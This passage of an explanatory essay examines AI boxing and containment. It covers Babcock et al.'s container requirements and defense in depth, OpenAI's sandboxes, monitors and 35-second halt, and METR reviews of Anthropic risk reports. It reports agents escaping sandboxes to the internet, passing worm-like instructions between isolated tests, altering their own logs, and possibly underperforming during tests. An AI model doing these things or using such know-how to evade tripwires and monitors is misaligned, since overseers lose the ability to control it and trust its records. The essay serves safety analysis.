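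But Green also sees a danger that isolating each agent more strongly would not remove. In a passage that Willison quotes, he points out that agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for one another in a shared location, and that those instructions changed what the recipients did. He compares this to the two halves of a *worm*, a malicious program that copies itself from one computer to the next. One half takes control of an agent, and the other is an agent that carries the instructions onward. On September 25, OpenAI reported that it had produced self-copying instructions of this kind in simulations but had observed no effects in the real world.

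Personal assistants already share far more than OpenAI's test agents did, because people connect them to email, work chats and shared documents. An engineer could stop such a worm by cutting those connections, but the connections are why people want the assistants.

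## What is a box still good for if it guarantees nothing?

Banks buy safes that a skilled enough burglar could open, because stopping most burglars is worth the money. An imperfect AI box could be worth building for the same reason. Its main drawback is that it makes the AI less useful, and Chalmers pointed out in 2010 how serious that drawback can be. An AI has to affect us in some way to be of any use or interest, and even watching it lets some information out. He concluded that a truly leakproof system is impossible, or at least pointless.

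A box that lets out only a little information can still be useful if operators choose questions for which a little is enough. Mathematics suits this well because a computer can check a formal proof. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Suppose a strictly boxed AI worked on a similar question, with a proof checker inside the box, and the box let out a single bit only after the checker accepted a proof. People would learn that the theorem is true, and the AI could control only whether they learned it.

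Mathematicians would find this frustrating because they usually want to know why a theorem is true. Releasing the proof would help, but it would also let the AI choose among many ways of writing it.

On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that once people let an AI affect the world in order to use it, "you lose the safety in the process." This is too strong when the AI's only output is a one-bit report on a proof. The claim is much closer to the truth for the work AI companies have in mind, such as inventing new technologies, because no computer can check an invention the way it checks a proof.

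### What if a rival doesn't use a box?

Even a perfect box protects people only from the AI inside it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if one company confined its AI so tightly that it had no freedom to act, an AI from "a more reckless actor" would gain control of the future.

Cost therefore matters as much as strength. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy judge the existing proposals, including Yampolskiy's and Christiano's, too burdensome for competitive projects to adopt. They sort containment measures by what they cost the developer:

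- *Light* containment costs about as much as developing or using a software library.
- *Medium* containment noticeably slows the AI down or makes it harder to develop.
- *Heavy* containment severely limits the AI's performance, development or usefulness. Restricting its output to a few multiple-choice answers falls in this class.

How much delay a company can accept from containment depends on its lead. Suppose it is six months ahead of a rival that uses no box, and the two would otherwise progress equally fast. If containment makes the company's work take 20 percent longer, the rival catches up after three years. If the work takes ten times as long, the rival catches up in less than seven months.

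The people using an inconvenient box can also weaken it. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, worry that a researcher who runs into one of the container's limitations will break something critical to security to get around it. They want developers to publish container software with its source code and documentation, so that other projects can adopt it easily. That would make containment easier for a rival who is willing to use a box but wouldn't build one. A rival who doesn't want a box would need some other reason to use it, such as a law.

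### Is an imperfect box worth having?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom treats boxing as a temporary supplement to giving an AI good goals. Unless people intend to keep a superintelligence locked up forever, they will eventually have to rely on its goals.

Babcock and colleagues agree that containment isn't a long-term solution, but see the box as a place to develop something better. They mention two properties that developers might test there. *Value learning* means that an AI learns what people value and acts on it, and *corrigibility* means that it helps its creators find and fix its faults, or at least doesn't resist. An AI with both properties wouldn't need a box, but developers are very unlikely to get them right on the first try, and the box is meant to contain the attempts that go wrong.

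They don't expect a box to hold a superintelligence. They searched a public database of security flaws and found that every major sandboxing product they looked at had had a critical one within the previous two years. They write that people could probably fix the flaws that are easy enough for people to find, but that this gives no reason to think the products would withstand anything smarter than people.

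Yudkowsky and Soares also think that good goals could work in principle, and that boxing an AI with bad goals could not. So all these writers expect safety to depend on an AI's goals in the end. They differ over how much a box can contribute before then, which depends largely on how long AI systems stay near human level. Researchers in a secure laboratory can learn a great deal if that stage lasts for years, but they may barely have time to interpret their first results if it lasts for weeks. Even a long stage wouldn't fully answer Yudkowsky's worry about problems that appear only later.

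Supporters of partial boxing sometimes compare it to a handicap in chess. An amateur may lose every game to a strong program that plays without its queen, yet usually win if the program gives up its rooks as well. An AI that is smarter than its keepers but has no network, few tools and little time might also lose to them. The comparison is encouraging for systems slightly above human level, but keepers who don't know how capable an AI is can't tell how much they need to restrict it.

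A leaky box could do harm if people trust it too much. Suppose a box halves the chance that each experiment ends in an escape. If operators then feel safe enough to run three times as many experiments, the expected number of escapes rises by half. This is a reason to decide which experiments to run before relying on the box, not a reason to give up the box.

### What a container for testing must do

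Researchers who want to study an AI need a box that gives them true results as well as one that is hard to leave. *The AGI Containment Problem* lists six requirements:

| Requirement | What the container should achieve |
|---|---|
| No unintended channels | Developers know exactly what the AI interacts with, including through radio interference or files left over from earlier tests |
| Trustworthy records | The AI can't control the logs or what a programmer sees when inspecting it |
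| Reliable checks | Automatic *tripwires* stop the AI if it breaks out of part of its containment, and the AI can neither remove them nor study them in detail |
| Reproducibility | The same inputs give the same results, so developers can repeat and examine strange behavior |
| Secure reset | The hardware returns to a clean state after every test |
| Test isolation | Experiments that run at the same time can't communicate |

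Disconnecting the computer from outside networks meets only some of the requirements on this list. It doesn't stop an AI from falsifying a test or leaving something behind in the hardware. OpenAI's agents showed why the other requirements matter in July, when they passed messages between supposedly isolated tests and some altered their own logs. Reproducibility requires the same deterministic computing that davidad recommended for keeping an AI ignorant of its surroundings, so a developer who used it would get both benefits.

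Babcock and his coauthors knew of no software that met all six requirements, and they expected every component to have flaws. They therefore proposed *defense in depth*, in which an AI can attack an outer layer only after it has broken through the inner ones. This gives the operators time to respond, because the first breach can set off an alarm while the remaining layers still hold. If each of three breaches has an independent 50 percent chance of going unnoticed, all three will go unnoticed one time in eight. The chances are no longer independent if the AI learns how the alarms work while breaking through the first layer, which is why the list requires operators to hide the tripwires from it.

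Developers test an AI to find out how dangerous it is, but however good their containers are, they need to know this before they can choose one for the test. As Babcock and his coauthors put it, the tests that would reveal whether testing is safe "are not necessarily safe themselves." Developers can reduce this risk by starting with weaker systems and increasing ability in small steps, as long as each step really is small.

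### How OpenAI contains its models now

OpenAI rebuilt its containment after the incidents of the summer and autumn. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported on October 23 that OpenAI's frontier models would no longer have internet access during training. Other organizations have also become stricter. Britain's AI Security Institute no longer turns on internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

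OpenAI's research systems now place a model behind three barriers: a sandbox that limits its permissions, a virtual machine that separates its work from the underlying computer, and a boundary around the whole cluster that blocks the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that one compromised task or supporting service should not be enough to give a model unauthorized internet access. In July, agents had used a single shared service both as a message board and as a way out of containment.

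OpenAI also has its strongest models attack these barriers continually. The company's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the attacking models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between isolated tasks. It is much better to find these weaknesses in a planned attack than in a training run. But the results also show that engineers who were strengthening a box, weeks after a famous escape, still left routes for a model to find.

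OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face break-in that isolation alone can't contain highly capable models, so it has added more monitoring. In the system it described in August, simple detectors check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automatic investigators. Staff should receive an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert is among the most serious, they should pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The system counts as medium containment by the standards of *The AGI Containment Problem*.

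An alert helps only if somebody can stop the model. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September, OpenAI expected a training run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. The company has since described a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the system itself goes down, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. The halt works on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop button into a program.

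Thirty-five seconds is fast enough to interrupt the theft of a model's weights, but not to stop a short harmful message. That time also starts only when a person decides to intervene or an automatic rule is triggered.

Developers can bring such measures together in a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already rely on safety cases. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigor of aviation and nuclear power is hard because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability. AI developers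 also keep replacing the system they have just studied, while an aircraft engineer can learn from thousands of flights by the same model of plane.

OpenAI's box covers a model only in its early stages. After the research stage and a safety review, employees start using the model for real work, with access to the internet and the company's internal chats, source code and infrastructure. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI regards this as a major change in the danger. From then on, the company relies less on isolation and more on the model's goals, classifiers and monitoring. Babcock and his coauthors gave containment a similar role, which is to let developers collect evidence about a model before they release it. A model that fooled the developers during this testing could be released without having to break out.

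### How can anyone test a limited claim?

Outsiders can check a claim about named systems, unlike a guarantee. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its AI automating research was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models. METR examined that argument in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported the conclusion. Two months later, Anthropic disclosed Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that the February claim didn't cover.

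A similar claim about a box would name the model, the tools it may use, how many copies may run at once and for how long. Testers would then need attackers at least as skilled as the model. *The AGI Containment Problem* suggests putting a security researcher in the AI's position to see what they can do. To measure the model's skill, testers have to get it to perform at its best. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists this among the commitments AI companies make. One of the open-ended challenges in METR's *June 2026 progress report* is to hack METR's own infrastructure.

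The number of test attacks matters too. As with spot checks of an oracle's answers, a thousand failed attacks in a row are still consistent with a success rate of about 0.3 percent. At that rate, if a company ran 50,000 agents and each tried to escape once, up to 150 could succeed. To lower that limit to one escape, testers would need 150,000 failed attacks in a row. AI attackers can make that many attempts and human experts can't, which is a strong argument for OpenAI's approach.

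This arithmetic assumes that the test attacks are as good as the real ones would be. For a company's newest model, the best available attacker may be the model itself, and it might not try its hardest. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as limitations of its argument that models might have stronger hidden abilities, or be aware more often that they are being tested, than the company believes. A model that held back during testing could lead the company to underestimate the model's abilities and overestimate the box's security.

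Tests can also be too easy to show where a model's abilities end. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 a set of 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find a quick upper limit on what the model could do. The model solved some that no public model in METR's earlier evaluations had solved, and METR couldn't establish a limit without more hard tasks. Instead, it used the broader trend and a little additional evidence from Anthropic to judge that the model was roughly the advance people would have expected. The trend is reasonable evidence about a typical new model, but it would be least reliable for one that broke the trend.

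In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through *misalignment*, which means having goals their developers didn't intend. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of the company's safeguards or its training of the models' goals. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

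The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. The internal version contained examples that the public one left out, and these made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If a model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, that reason for confidence weakens as the model improves. A box can compensate for some of that loss, but only if developers test it against the improved model. Anthropic's rating of this risk rose from "very low" in February to "low" in August, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's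 Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from automated research had been low, but thought the models Anthropic had on July 15 might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning.

A new model is a reason to renew a claim, and so is giving an existing model better tools or running more copies of it, since either change can make it more dangerous. A test in which one agent fails to leave a sandbox is weak evidence of what 10,000 cooperating agents could do. Safeguards can also lapse while the model stays the same. The same commentary notes that in August Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons that the company had not noticed for eleven months.
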